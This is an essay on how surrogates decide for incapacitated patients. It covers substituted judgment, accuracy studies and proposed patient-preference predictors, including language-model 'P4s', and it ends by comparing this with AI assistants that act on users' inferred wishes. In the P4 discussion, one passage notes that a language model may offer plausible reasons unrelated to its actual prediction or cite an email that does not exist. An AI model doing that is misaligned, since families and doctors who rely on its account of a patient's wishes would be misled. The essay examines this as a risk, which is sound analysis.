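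A mistaken surrogate also claims less under the best interests standard. If the surveyor's son wrongly thinks treatment would benefit her, he has misjudged what is good for her, but if he uses substituted judgment and wrongly says she would have refused treatment, he has also attributed to her a decision she would have rejected.

### Can a standard guide people who often miss it?

Brock calls the three standards "guidance principles". On this view, substituted judgment is a goal for surrogates, and their failures to reach it do not show that the goal is wrong. In the same way, we don't conclude from wrongful convictions that juries should stop trying to find out who is guilty.

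The comparison with juries works only if surrogates get closer to the patient's choice by aiming at it than by aiming at something else. The standard experiment doesn't test this, because researchers ask every surrogate to predict the patient's choice. They would have to ask some surrogates to choose what is best for the patient instead, then compare how often each group matched the patient's answers. It is quite possible that the two groups would score about the same.

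But even when it doesn't make surrogates more accurate, trying to decide as the patient would have is useful because it rules out some reasons for a decision. A son who must explain what his mother would have wanted cannot simply say that he could not bear to lose her, or that the nursing home was expensive. Relatives and doctors can ask him for evidence of her wishes.

The accuracy figures are also averages over surrogates with a great deal of evidence and surrogates with almost none. Nobody would ignore what Brother Fox told his religious order about life support because the average surrogate is right 68% of the time. Mr Justice Charles was sure beyond reasonable doubt about Paul Briggs after hearing from his family and testing what they told him. The critics' argument does not apply to cases with evidence this good, because in those cases it is false that the surrogate predicts badly.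 The argument does succeed when a relative has little to go on, and then it is better to decide openly by the patient's interests, as *Conroy*'s objective tests allow.

### Do patients care more about who decides?

The critics assume that a surrogate respects the patient's autonomy only by matching the patient's choice. But people also exercise autonomy by handing decisions to others. Someone who asks a friend to order for them at a restaurant can't fairly complain if the friend picks a dish they would not have picked. Brock similarly argues that granting a power of attorney gives the agent a right to decide, and is not just evidence of whom the patient trusts.

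Researchers have asked patients in several studies whether they see it this way. In 1992 Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Of these patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. So about three in five would let others depart to some extent from a wish they had just stated. Presumably at least as many would forgive someone who honestly tried to guess an unstated wish and got it wrong.

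*Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999) supports the same conclusion. Patients were most comfortable with laws that give families authority over end-of-life decisions, and 91% wanted to include relatives in planning their care, while 36% wanted to include doctors. Some patients may have no settled preference for a surrogate to predict. In *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease*, many patients could say broadly what they wanted but not what they would choose in specific circumstances. Eight of the 17 patients were content to let their family and the medical staff decide in their best interests.

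In *How would terminally ill patients have others make decisions for them*, Sulmasy, Hughes and colleagues (2007) interviewed 147 people with cancer, heart failure or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement) at the start of the study and again three and six months later. If they lost capacity, most patients wanted shared decision-making based on both their own wishes and their relatives' judgment, with slightly more weight on their own wishes. Older patients were more willing to rely on others, while women and college graduates wanted more independence.

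Nolan, Narenda and colleagues (2004) reported earlier results from 130 such patients in *Terminally Ill Patients' Preferences for Involving Family and Physician in Treatment Decisions*. Only 7% gave their family's opinion more weight than the doctor's when they imagined deciding for themselves, but 33% did when they imagined being too ill to speak. Similarly, 15% would defer to the doctor while they could still decide, but 39% would defer to the doctor's judgment over their own previously stated wishes if they were too ill to speak.

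Frey and colleagues assigned 618 people online to imagine being either an incapacitated patient or a patient's relative, and asked them to rank six ways of making a vital treatment decision. Both groups preferred a surrogate whom the patient had chosen, followed by a family discussion and then a family vote. They ranked a doctor, the relative named by law and a statistical rule lowest. Fifty people in retirement homes gave a similar order, although some of the differences were unclear in so small a group. Since the family-based methods were also about equally accurate, Frey and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should give more weight to how patients want the decision made.

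This is the best of the replies, but it supports substituted judgment less than it first appears to. If a patient gives her husband complete leeway, he respects her autonomy whether or not he predicts her choice, so he doesn't need the standard. If she gives him none, his accuracy matters as much as the critics say. Between those extremes, her wishes and his judgment both count. These studies support letting trusted people decide, which is different from requiring them to reconstruct the patient's choice.

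The reply is also weakest for the surrogates who decide most often, the relatives whom a statute names because the patient named nobody. People in the Swiss study ranked that arrangement low. The surveyor's son, who is one of these relatives, could ask how much freedom his mother would have wanted him to have, but he knows much less about that than about her views on nursing homes. Relatives in general seem to judge this poorly. When Hammami and colleagues asked them to predict how much say the other person would want the family to have, they chose the correct option out of five 47% of the time.

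Patients' answers are not very stable either. In the study by Sulmasy and colleagues, only 57% chose the same degree of control at three months as at the start, although the average barely changed. As patients lived longer with their illness, they also wanted doctors to rely more on the patient's wishes and less on the doctor's own idea of the patient's best interests. A doctor who wants to know how much leeway to allow has to ask the patient, possibly more than once.

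### What surrogates aim at, and what it costs them

The accuracy studies test surrogates on a task that many of them are not attempting, because they think first of the patient's well-being. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, 72% of 296 surrogates named the patient's age as a factor in decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Only 27% named the patient's values, compared with 84% of 351 physicians. That gap is wide, although the physicians may have been giving the answer they learned in training, and a daughter who says "he's 91" may be thinking partly of what her father used to say about being old.

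A surrogate who chooses what seems kindest is not predicting what the patient would choose, so her choice is not a bad prediction. Whether she is doing something wrong depends on how much leeway the patient wanted her to have. A patient who wanted to give her none has reason to object, unlike one who trusted her to look after him.

Deciding can also distress surrogates. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* describes a review of 40 studies by Wendler and Rid (2011). Most of the studies surveyed surrogates months or years after they had made a decision, usually about the end of life. At least a third of surrogates had suffered emotionally from deciding, most often reporting stress, guilt about their decision and doubt about whether it was right. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped the patient.

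Knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences eased the burden more often than anything else did. This counts in favour of substituted judgment when the patient left good evidence of her wishes, since a son who knows what his mother wanted can feel that she made the decision and he carried it out. When she left almost no evidence, the standard may make things worse, because he has to give an answer he has no way of finding and may keep wondering whether he got it wrong. The standard could also make him surer than he should be, since the relief comes from believing that he knows, and relatives' confidence is only loosely related to their accuracy.

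Even a surrogate's good decision may not be carried out. *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* (Comer, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) examined 363 hospital patients aged 65 or older who lacked capacity, and their surrogates. Each surrogate said whether care should aim at comfort, prolonging life or something in between. According to the medical records, 169 patients (46.6%) received at least one treatment that conflicted with the surrogate's goal.

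That figure compares care with what the surrogate wanted, so it doesn't show how often hospitals went against the patient. Most of the mismatches involved "full code" status, an instruction to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops, which these hospitals assumed unless someone ordered otherwise. Full code status accounted for 93 of the 94 mismatches among patients whose surrogates wanted in-between care, and some of those surrogates might have accepted resuscitation if a doctor had asked. Under a narrower definition that counted only intensive care, ventilation, surgery or resuscitation for patients whose surrogates wanted comfort care, 62 patients (17%) had a mismatch. But 10 patients whose surrogates had wanted comfort or in-between care received cardiopulmonary resuscitation.

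Mismatches were less common where surrogates rated communication with the hospital more highly, but better communication may not prevent them. SUPPORT, an earlier American study of about 9,000 seriously ill patients in five hospitals, published in 1995, tested a programme that gave families and doctors more information about prognosis and repeated chances to discuss the patient's wishes. The programme did not improve doctors' knowledge of whether patients wanted resuscitation, or reduce the time patients spent in intensive care before death.

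### Fitting the standard to the practice

Berger and colleagues (2008) compared research on how surrogates decide with the usual order of standards. They concluded that the order gives some guidance but does not easily accommodate many things that matter to patients and families, or the ways many of them prefer to decide. They wanted to reconcile the standards with practice for the patient's benefit.

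The usual order deals awkwardly with a decision's effect on the family. Under Brock's ordered principles, relatives' interests count only as far as the patient would have counted them, or as far as the patient's own good depends on theirs. Yet he thinks fairness sometimes justifies giving those interests weight of their own, for example when keeping a parent with dementia at home would take over a daughter's life. A surrogate who considers the family's interests is therefore not always breaking the rules, though a ventilator decision seldom affects anyone as much as it affects the patient.

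The leeway studies suggest a simple way to carry out a reconciliation. A doctor helping someone write an advance directive can ask who should decide, which wishes are fixed, and how far the surrogate may depart from the rest. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) observes that people who complete a directive often just name a relative. Unless the patient also answers the other two questions, that relative cannot tell whether the patient meant "do what I would do" or "do what you think best".

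In 2017, Wendler described a widely supported form of substituted judgment in which the surrogate and clinicians discuss the medical evidence and the patient's values, goals and preferences, and the surrogate then tries to work out what the patient would have decided. He thought that, to the extent this works, it respects an incapacitated patient's autonomy about as much as anyone could ask, though he acknowledged difficulties in practice.

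The conversation should remove some errors, such as the bus driver's mistake about ventilators. It cannot supply evidence that the patient never left, and Frey's families gained only about three percentage points by talking. Its main advantage is that surrogates can say how sure they are. The surveyor's son could tell her doctors about the nursing home and the broken hip, and add that he has no idea whether she would have accepted two weeks on a ventilator for an even chance of waking. The doctors could then weigh his evidence properly, which they could not do if they had asked him only for a yes or no.

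## Can an algorithm predict a patient's choice, and should its prediction count?

The surveyor's doctors could also estimate what she would want without asking her son. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule, built from published surveys of Americans, that uses only a patient's medical condition and prospects. Most respondents thought that being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate was no better than death, and many wanted life-saving treatment if it had even a 1% chance of restoring them to a state they found acceptable. The rule therefore predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise.

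The researchers tested the rule on the hypothetical scenarios from the studies of surrogates they had reviewed a year earlier. If the rule predicted refusal in a scenario and 80% of patients had refused, it scored 80%. Across the scenarios they could use, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases, although it used no information about the individual patient, and surrogates were right in 78.4%.

The test was fairly easy for the rule, because the researchers dropped any scenario whose outcome the surveys of public opinion did not cover. Surrogates were also more accurate here than their usual 68%. Shalowitz and colleagues think the remaining scenarios were easier because they involved familiar conditions and treatments, such as coma and resuscitation. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, only a word like "unlikely". For these, the researchers had the rule predict refusal whenever the description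 sounded bad, so they were not really testing a 1% threshold.

The rule gives sensible answers for some of the patients discussed so far. It predicts that Brother Fox would refuse his respirator and that the bus driver, who is expected to wake with her mind intact, would accept a ventilator. For the surveyor, the answer depends on whether someone who can speak only a few words counts as able to communicate. If she does, the rule predicts that she would accept the ventilator, regardless of what she said about dependence.

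### From a rule to a database

Shalowitz and colleagues saw the rule as a first version of something more detailed. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full proposal for a *patient preference predictor* (PPP), an algorithm that predicts a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Researchers would first survey a large, representative sample of the public. Respondents would give their age, sex, religion, education, health, general values and relevant experiences, and say which treatments they would want in a range of imagined illnesses. Researchers would then fit a statistical model relating these characteristics to the choices. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want each treatment.

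Shalowitz and colleagues gave the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If the database showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that situation, they thought this would be strong evidence that he would refuse too. The method relies on a characteristic only to the extent that the data link it to particular choices, and they stressed that it does not assume everyone in a group agrees.

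*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged for a PPP. It could inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates. It could set a weak default, which doctors would follow unless a surrogate objected. Or it could set a strong default, which doctors would follow unless there was a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicted with the patient's values.

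The choice between these roles depends on how much a relative's opinion should change the estimate. Suppose that, according to the database, 80% of people like the patient would refuse a treatment, so the odds of refusal are 4 to 1. Suppose also that relatives predict correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer the patient would give. A relative's prediction of refusal then multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and a prediction of acceptance divides them by the same number.

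| Evidence in addition to the database | Odds of refusal | Probability that the patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A relative predicts refusal | 9.3 to 1 | 90% |
| A relative predicts acceptance | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| The patient said repeatedly that she would want the treatment | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |

The last row assumes that a patient who would accept the treatment is ten times as likely to have said such things as one who would refuse it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a relative's unsupported guess should seldom outweigh a large majority, while the patient's own words often should. Two weak sources of evidence can also be strong enough together. In the *Cruzan* example where wrongly stopping treatment was four times as bad as wrongly continuing it, stopping required a probability above 80% that the patient would refuse treatment. The database alone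 only just reaches that level, and a relative's prediction alone would give 70% if patients were otherwise evenly split, but together they give 90%.

The calculation treats the relative's opinion as independent evidence. If relatives mostly assume that the patient agrees with everyone else, their agreement with the database adds less evidence than the table indicates.

### A model of one person

The main complaint about the PPP was that it used no information specific to the patient. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, to address this. The P4 would be a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers would then fine-tune the model, or train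 it further, on a smaller set of texts by or about the patient, so that its output takes on the features of those texts.

The texts could include emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. While they still had capacity, patients could also answer questions about imagined illnesses, or take part in choice experiments that make them trade, for example, longer survival against better health. If a patient had already lost capacity, the developers could add her relatives' answers to questions about her. They could also start from a model trained on population surveys, in which case the P4 would include a kind of PPP.

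A P4 would predict which treatments the patient wants, how she would want others to decide (for example, how far to involve her family), and how certain she is about both. Earp and colleagues illustrate this with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A PPP might predict that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while a P4 trained on her own writing might predict that she would probably want it to continue.

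All of this was hypothetical in 2024. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they had still not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. The evidence so far comes from simpler predictors and from language models doing related tasks.

### How well do the predictors work?

Two critics of the P4, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, ran the most relevant test with their colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey about health, ageing and retirement to train models that predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another added the kind of information found in health records, and a third also used the person's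 answers about their preferences. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth.

All three models predicted better than the participants' partners. The best reached an average accuracy of 70.6%, similar to or slightly better than the usual estimates of surrogates' accuracy. But in the smaller Swiss survey of couples described earlier, 63% of people wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 63%. The best model would have improved on that by seven or eight points, correcting only about a fifth of the program's mistakes. This gain is useful, especially if partners did worse than the program, but modest for a model that had data on the person's other preferences. The test also covered only one treatment.

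To compare a P4 directly with surrogates, researchers would have to recruit patients and relatives in pairs, and a first trial might be small. Suppose a trial has 12 pairs and asks for five predictions about each patient, 60 in all. Suppose also that the model is right 49 times, surrogates on their own 33 times, and surrogates who can see the model's predictions 37 times.

Twelve pairs would be too few to show how accurate such a model is in general. The model gets 16 more answers right than the unassisted surrogates, a large enough difference that its advantage is probably real for these people. The surrogates get only four more right when they see the predictions, which could easily be chance. Both comparisons are less certain than the number of answers suggests, because answers from the same pair are not independent.

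These surrogates could have matched the model's score by copying every prediction, so they must often have kept their own opinion when the model was right. They might have distrusted it or believed they knew the person better. Most proposals would leave the decision with the surrogate, so an accurate predictor will improve decisions only when surrogates follow its predictions. Requiring them to do so would raise their score, but it would also stop them from correcting the model's mistakes.

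Tests of language models have had mixed results. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), gave existing models simulated clinical notes and profiles of patients' values. According to Earp and colleagues, the models produced medically reasonable recommendations. This shows that a model can use a description of someone's values, but because the cases were simulated, it doesn't show that the model can discover those values or predict what a real patient would choose.

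Other researchers have given models a sample of a person's choices and asked them to predict the rest. The conference abstract *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a test of the language model GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients modelled on real people's choices about cancer care. Each patient answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Another abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), reports that GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions rose from about 76 after one example to about 79 after three or five. A model's confidence does not measure its accuracy, however. Both abstracts describe the approach as promising, but the second warns that performance can depend on how researchers word the prompt.

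In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's moral choices and asked them to predict others. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers was right about 82% of the time, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision, so the examples contained enough information but the language models did not use it well. These were choices about moral priorities, and the result may not carry over to decisions about one's own treatment. Still, it suggests that developers should compare a P4 with much simpler models before concluding that it needs a language model.

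Earp and colleagues put a good deal of weight on a study that built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But 85% of people's own consistency is not the same as 85% accuracy. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation with this score is right 68% of the time, the same as the average surrogate. (The comparison is only rough, because survey questions may have more than two possible answers.)

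A high score of this kind doesn't show that a simulation can predict what sets an individual's answers apart either. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) re-examines another set of simulated people, built from the records of participants in a survey data set called Twin-2K-500. The language model reached 89.0% of the participants' own consistency, while predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. The paper recommends testing instead whether predictions are higher for the people whose answers are higher. Predicting the average for everyone cannot do well on that test. A trial of a P4 should include a similar test, because a P4 is built to recognise patients who differ from the majority.

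Developers in Singapore are working on a P4 that learns from a person's reactions to a series of scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that tracks how someone's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and not being a burden, shift between situations. The tool would also show which values led to each suggestion. The developers report 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype but give no sample size. This figure would be much weaker evidence of accurate prediction if participants saw the system's suggestion before giving their own answer, because people may readily accept a plausible suggestion. A stricter test would record each person's answer first.

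Sim and colleagues (2025) explored using AI agents in advance care planning. They were partly concerned with people who have nobody to speak for them and would have to rely on strangers, such as public guardians.

### What is the right answer?

All the accuracy tests treat a person's own answers as correct. But Earp and colleagues now agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that a P4 should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or a passing mood would have led her to refuse it. This is close to Phillips and Wendler's endorsed life approach.

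If that is the aim, matching answers to a questionnaire is as imperfect a test for a P4 as it is for surrogates. The test would count a P4 as wrong if it corrected for the bus driver's mistake about ventilators and predicted that the driver would accept one.

Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully validate a method for predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes, because the patient cannot confirm the answer. Even if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them. Besides using hypothetical scenarios, they suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict these people's preferences from earlier data, ask them shortly before they lose capacity, and ask again if they recover. This would come closer to real decisions. But to test whether a prediction fits a patient's values, researchers would also need to correct the patient's factual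 mistakes and let them reconsider before recording the answer.

### Does an accurate prediction respect autonomy?

Some philosophers think that doctors who followed a PPP would fail to respect the patient, even if it predicted patients' choices better than their families could. In 2018 Nathaniel Sharadin compared the PPP to a problem about evidence in court. If an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian and one company owns 80% of the buses in town, that company is probably responsible. But many people think a court should not hold it liable on that figure alone, because the figure has no connection with what happened on the road. Sharadin argued that anyone who finds this kind of evidence troubling in court should be troubled by a PPP for the same reason.

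The comparison is good, but hospitals and courts are in different positions. A court that lacks proper evidence can dismiss the claim and leave things as they were, while a hospital that declines to use statistics still has to treat the patient or let her die. If it treats everyone by default, it is also acting on an assumption about what patients want or a judgment about what is good for them. The worry about statistics is a reason to look for evidence about the individual, but not to ignore statistics when there is nothing else.

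Stephen John objects to the kind of reasons a PPP relies on. In the strong version of his view, as Earp and colleagues describe it, people who decide for a patient should consider only the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have. The surveyor would never have decided about a ventilator by asking what most retired professional women in her region want. A PPP might even use her insurance status, which she would probably think irrelevant.

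In 2022, E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler reviewed the autonomy-based criticisms of the PPP and concluded that they do not justify rejecting it. One argument for their conclusion is that a patient's reasons for a choice differ from the evidence of what she would choose. The surveyor's son relies on the fact that she turned down a room in his house. She would not have considered that refusal either when deciding about a ventilator; she would have thought about what her life would be like afterwards. If surrogates could use only the evidence that the patient would have considered, they would have to ignore much of the knowledge that makes them useful.

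Patients may also want others to use statistics. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want doctors to use a preference predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% were opposed. Using a predictor fits how the first group want decisions made but not how the second group do, however accurate it is. The philosopher Jakob Mainz has raised a similar objection, that patients care about how others identify their wishes as well as which treatment they get.

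A P4 is supposed to predict these preferences about the process as well. But someone who objects to having software predict her choices would hardly accept its prediction that she wouldn't have minded. It would be better to ask people in advance whether they want a predictor used, for example when they complete an advance directive. For people who never said, the hospital has to choose a default and let relatives object.

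The P4 learns from the patient's own words and choices, so it avoids part of the objection about statistics. But Starke and Jox wrote in 2024 that respecting a patient means understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences. They argued that this understanding comes from knowing her and her story, and that a language model cannot have it.

Earp and colleagues reply that a surrogate can use a prediction without knowing the reason for it. It helps to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They add that relatives' low accuracy suggests that relatives often do not understand the patient's reasoning either. And a P4 can at least produce statements that look like reasons. In their example, the P4 predicts that John would not want to be kept alive if he could not communicate, and cites a 1990 email in which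 he wrote about a friend's father who had had a stroke.

This answers the objection when the only question is which option the patient would choose. Reasons matter when circumstances differ from those the patient had in mind. The bus driver's husband can see that her refusal does not apply to a three-week stay on a ventilator only because he knows why she refused. A language model may also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction, or cite an email that does not exist. The family would have to find and read John's email before relying on it.

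### Predictions are not decisions

Some critics think that even a perfect prediction would miss what matters about autonomy. Funer and Hempeler quote Buchanan and Brock's point that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". When a capable patient signs a directive, she makes a decision about her future treatment, much as signing a will disposes of her property. A prediction, even one based on years of her emails, only describes what she would probably have decided. The philosopher Marco Annoni similarly argues that the patient must have expressed the preference through some specific act of self-determination.

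They are right about directives, but this does not give doctors a reason to prefer relatives' guesses to an algorithm's, because the son's belief about what his mother would have chosen is not her decision either. Earp and colleagues accept that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and that an explicit decision ranks above any prediction.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about where to spend money. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into digital tools that help people plan their care as into prediction. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to complete advance directives. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning made end-of-life treatment more likely to match patients' goals.

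Ballantyne and Style have suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, so that she can correct and approve it. This would turn the prediction into her own decision and let her catch some of the P4's mistakes. But people often accept the text in front of them, so a doctor would need to go through the important choices with her, which would take much of the time that ordinary care planning does.

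### Is a P4 unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails on its own terms. It is supposed to be accurate and also to base its predictions on evidence from the individual patient. She considers two possibilities:

1. The patient's emails, posts and records contain evidence of what she would want in the present situation. The family and doctors would then do better to read that evidence directly, so the P4 is unnecessary.
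2. They contain no such evidence. The P4 will still give an answer, but it will draw on general patterns from the text that trained the original model. It is then no more personal than a PPP, and more misleading, because it appears to speak for the patient.

Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice has told a close friend in a message that she can think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but it would leave out that the message was recent, private and part of a long, thoughtful conversation. In another version, her records contain nothing relevant, but the P4 still predicts that she would want to stay alive.

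In the most realistic version, Alice's records conflict. For years she belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and she often repeated this view to her family. More recently she has told a friend that she doubts it, while still telling her family what they want to hear. Marchegiani expects the P4 to follow the view that appears most often, even though Alice may no longer hold it. Earp and colleagues had proposed training the model more heavily on the most relevant data, but Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which data are relevant can just read them.

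Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, source and a link, grouped by whether they favour or oppose treatment. The family and doctors would judge what the statements mean. They could see, for example, that Alice's most recent statements were to a friend. For using what a patient has written, this seems better than a P4 because anyone can check the statements against their sources. A retriever would find statements like John's email about the stroke, which Earp and colleagues use to defend the P4.

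Marchegiani admits that a retriever exposes more private information. A search for views about illness could reveal an affair or a loss of faith, and it would show other people's messages too. She suggests asking someone bound by confidentiality to review the results first. A P4 may reveal less, and hospitals could run it on their own computers, but it would still train on the same private material.

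Her dilemma is less convincing as an argument against all personalised prediction, because it overlooks evidence that bears on a decision only when combined. Suppose a patient has answered 40 questions that asked her to weigh survival against disability, and now faces a combination that none of them described. She has made no statement about it, but her answers may show how much survival she would give up to keep her independence. A model fitted to those answers could make a prediction that is both personal and new, as the simple neural network did for choices about moral priorities. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to a language model trained on whatever the patient happened to write than to a model trained on choices she made for this purpose.

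### What surrogates and doctors think

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made a medical decision for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. Doctors at four American hospitals referred them. After hearing how a PPP would work, 21 supported it if it made surrogates more accurate. One said that two heads are better than one, and another said it would give her a starting point instead of a blank sheet of paper. The other five would not have used it, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests and did not need a prediction of the patient's choice.

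The condition about accuracy matters because the surrogates were judging a tool that did not exist. The sample was also small and not random. But in the interviews, surrogates generally thought they should determine how decisions are made, including whether to use a PPP, even if the patient had a different preference. A patient who wants her doctors to follow the prediction may therefore be unable to count on her family to agree.

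German doctors were more sceptical. Refolo and colleagues describe a study that sent questionnaires to 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine. The doctors worried that software would make decisions less individual and less humane, and that nobody could explain its predictions. Earp and colleagues report that the doctors also saw possible benefits, such as greater objectivity and time savings.

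A predictor might make the decision easier or harder for surrogates. They might feel less responsible for a death if it agreed with them, but if it disagreed, they might feel they had to justify themselves to a machine, or keep wondering afterwards whether it had been right. Earp and colleagues accept that disagreement could be stressful, but think it could also prompt relatives to explain their reasons and notice when they are following their own wishes rather than the patient's. They would let families decline to see the prediction unless the patient was known to have wanted it used.

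### Bias and cost

The surrogates in Howard's study also worried that hospitals would use a PPP to deny patients expensive care, and that the PPP would be biased against minority groups. More than half of the surrogates were African American. Howard and colleagues note that African Americans are more likely to suspect that the health system limits the treatments they can have.

A predictor can be accurate on average but do poorly for a small group. Suppose 10% of patients belong to a minority with different preferences, and a predictor is right for 80% of the majority but only 50% of the minority. Its overall accuracy is 77%, which looks better than most surrogates, but for the minority it does no better than a coin toss. Adding race or religion to the model might correct some of these mistakes, but then two patients with the same illness and history could receive different predictions because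 of their race. Developers should at least report accuracy separately for each group, and doctors should give the prediction less weight for patients in groups where it does badly.

Cost could influence the threshold for acting on a prediction. A PPP produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high the probability of refusal must be before doctors stop treatment. A hospital that lowered the threshold from 80% to 60% would stop treating more patients, even if the predictions stayed the same, and it might save money. Refolo and colleagues report that supporters of predictors list lower spending on unwanted treatment among the benefits. Those savings are a benefit if patients really don't want the treatment, but they also give a hospital a reason to stop treatment that a patient would have wanted, a mistake that cannot be reversed. The threshold should therefore depend on how bad it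 is for the patient to lose wanted treatment and how bad it is to receive unwanted treatment, and the people who set it should not gain from the savings.

These risks remain mostly theoretical. In March 2025 Refolo and colleagues wrote that nobody had developed a working prototype for predicting patients' preferences in clinical practice. Starke's model has since appeared, but it is a proof of concept tested on survey answers, and the Singapore developers also call their P4 a proof of concept. None of these accounts describes a hospital using a predictor to decide about real patients, though one could be trying it without having published anything.

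Patients with no relatives or friends to consult have the most to gain from prediction, since otherwise a doctor or guardian who has never met them would decide. But a P4 would need personal data, which some of them will not have left. In Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, insists that a human surrogate is important even though time is a factor in these decisions. The article notes that some patients, such as young people hurt in accidents, may never have expressed a preference. A PPP could still estimate what similar people want, but doctors should present the result as a statistic, not as the patient's own view.

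## What does the medical precedent imply for AI that acts on inferred wishes?

AI assistants already act on guesses about what people want. An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account has to work out which messages need an answer and which bill to pay first, mostly without instructions from its user. The user is the assistant's *principal*, the person it acts for, just as a surrogate acts for a patient. An *inferred wish* is something the assistant believes, based on evidence, that the user wants but hasn't stated.

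Several papers have applied ideas from surrogate decision-making to AI that acts on inferred wishes. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on what it means for AI to assist someone, discusses the substituted judgment standard and the objection that proxies often cannot know what a person would want. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers how designers should identify the best interests of the people a system serves. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws a similar contrast from politics, between a delegate who does what constituents ask and a trustee who does what is best for them.

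The full comparison below is extrapolated from the medical rules, and only parts of it come from these authors. Suppose a freelance translator lets an assistant manage her email. On a Friday, while she is unreachable on a flight, her best client offers a well-paid job due on Monday and wants an answer within the hour.

| Medical doctrine | Counterpart for an assistant | In the translator's case |
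|---|---|---|
| Advance directive | Standing instruction | She has said "no weekend work", so it declines |
| Substituted judgment | Inferred wish | She left no instruction but has never refused this client, so it accepts |
| Best interests | Default that suits most users | It knows nothing about her habits, so it tells the client she will reply when she lands |
| Appointing an agent | Permission to act in her accounts | She lets it answer email but not sign contracts |
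| Loss of capacity | Being out of reach | She can decide for herself in two hours |

Standing instructions cause less trouble than advance directives because the translator can cancel hers at any time, whereas Margo, the contented woman with dementia, could not validly cancel hers. The conflict between earlier and present wishes returns when people use software to bind themselves. *Beneficent Intelligence* gives the example of someone who knows she is vulnerable to fraud and, in a calm moment, sets up a system that disconnects scam calls or blocks gift card purchases after a scam message. The system may then block a purchase she now wants to make. Some tools also test capacity crudely, treating failure at simple arithmetic as a sign that the user is drunk, though a sober person who is bad at arithmetic would fail too.

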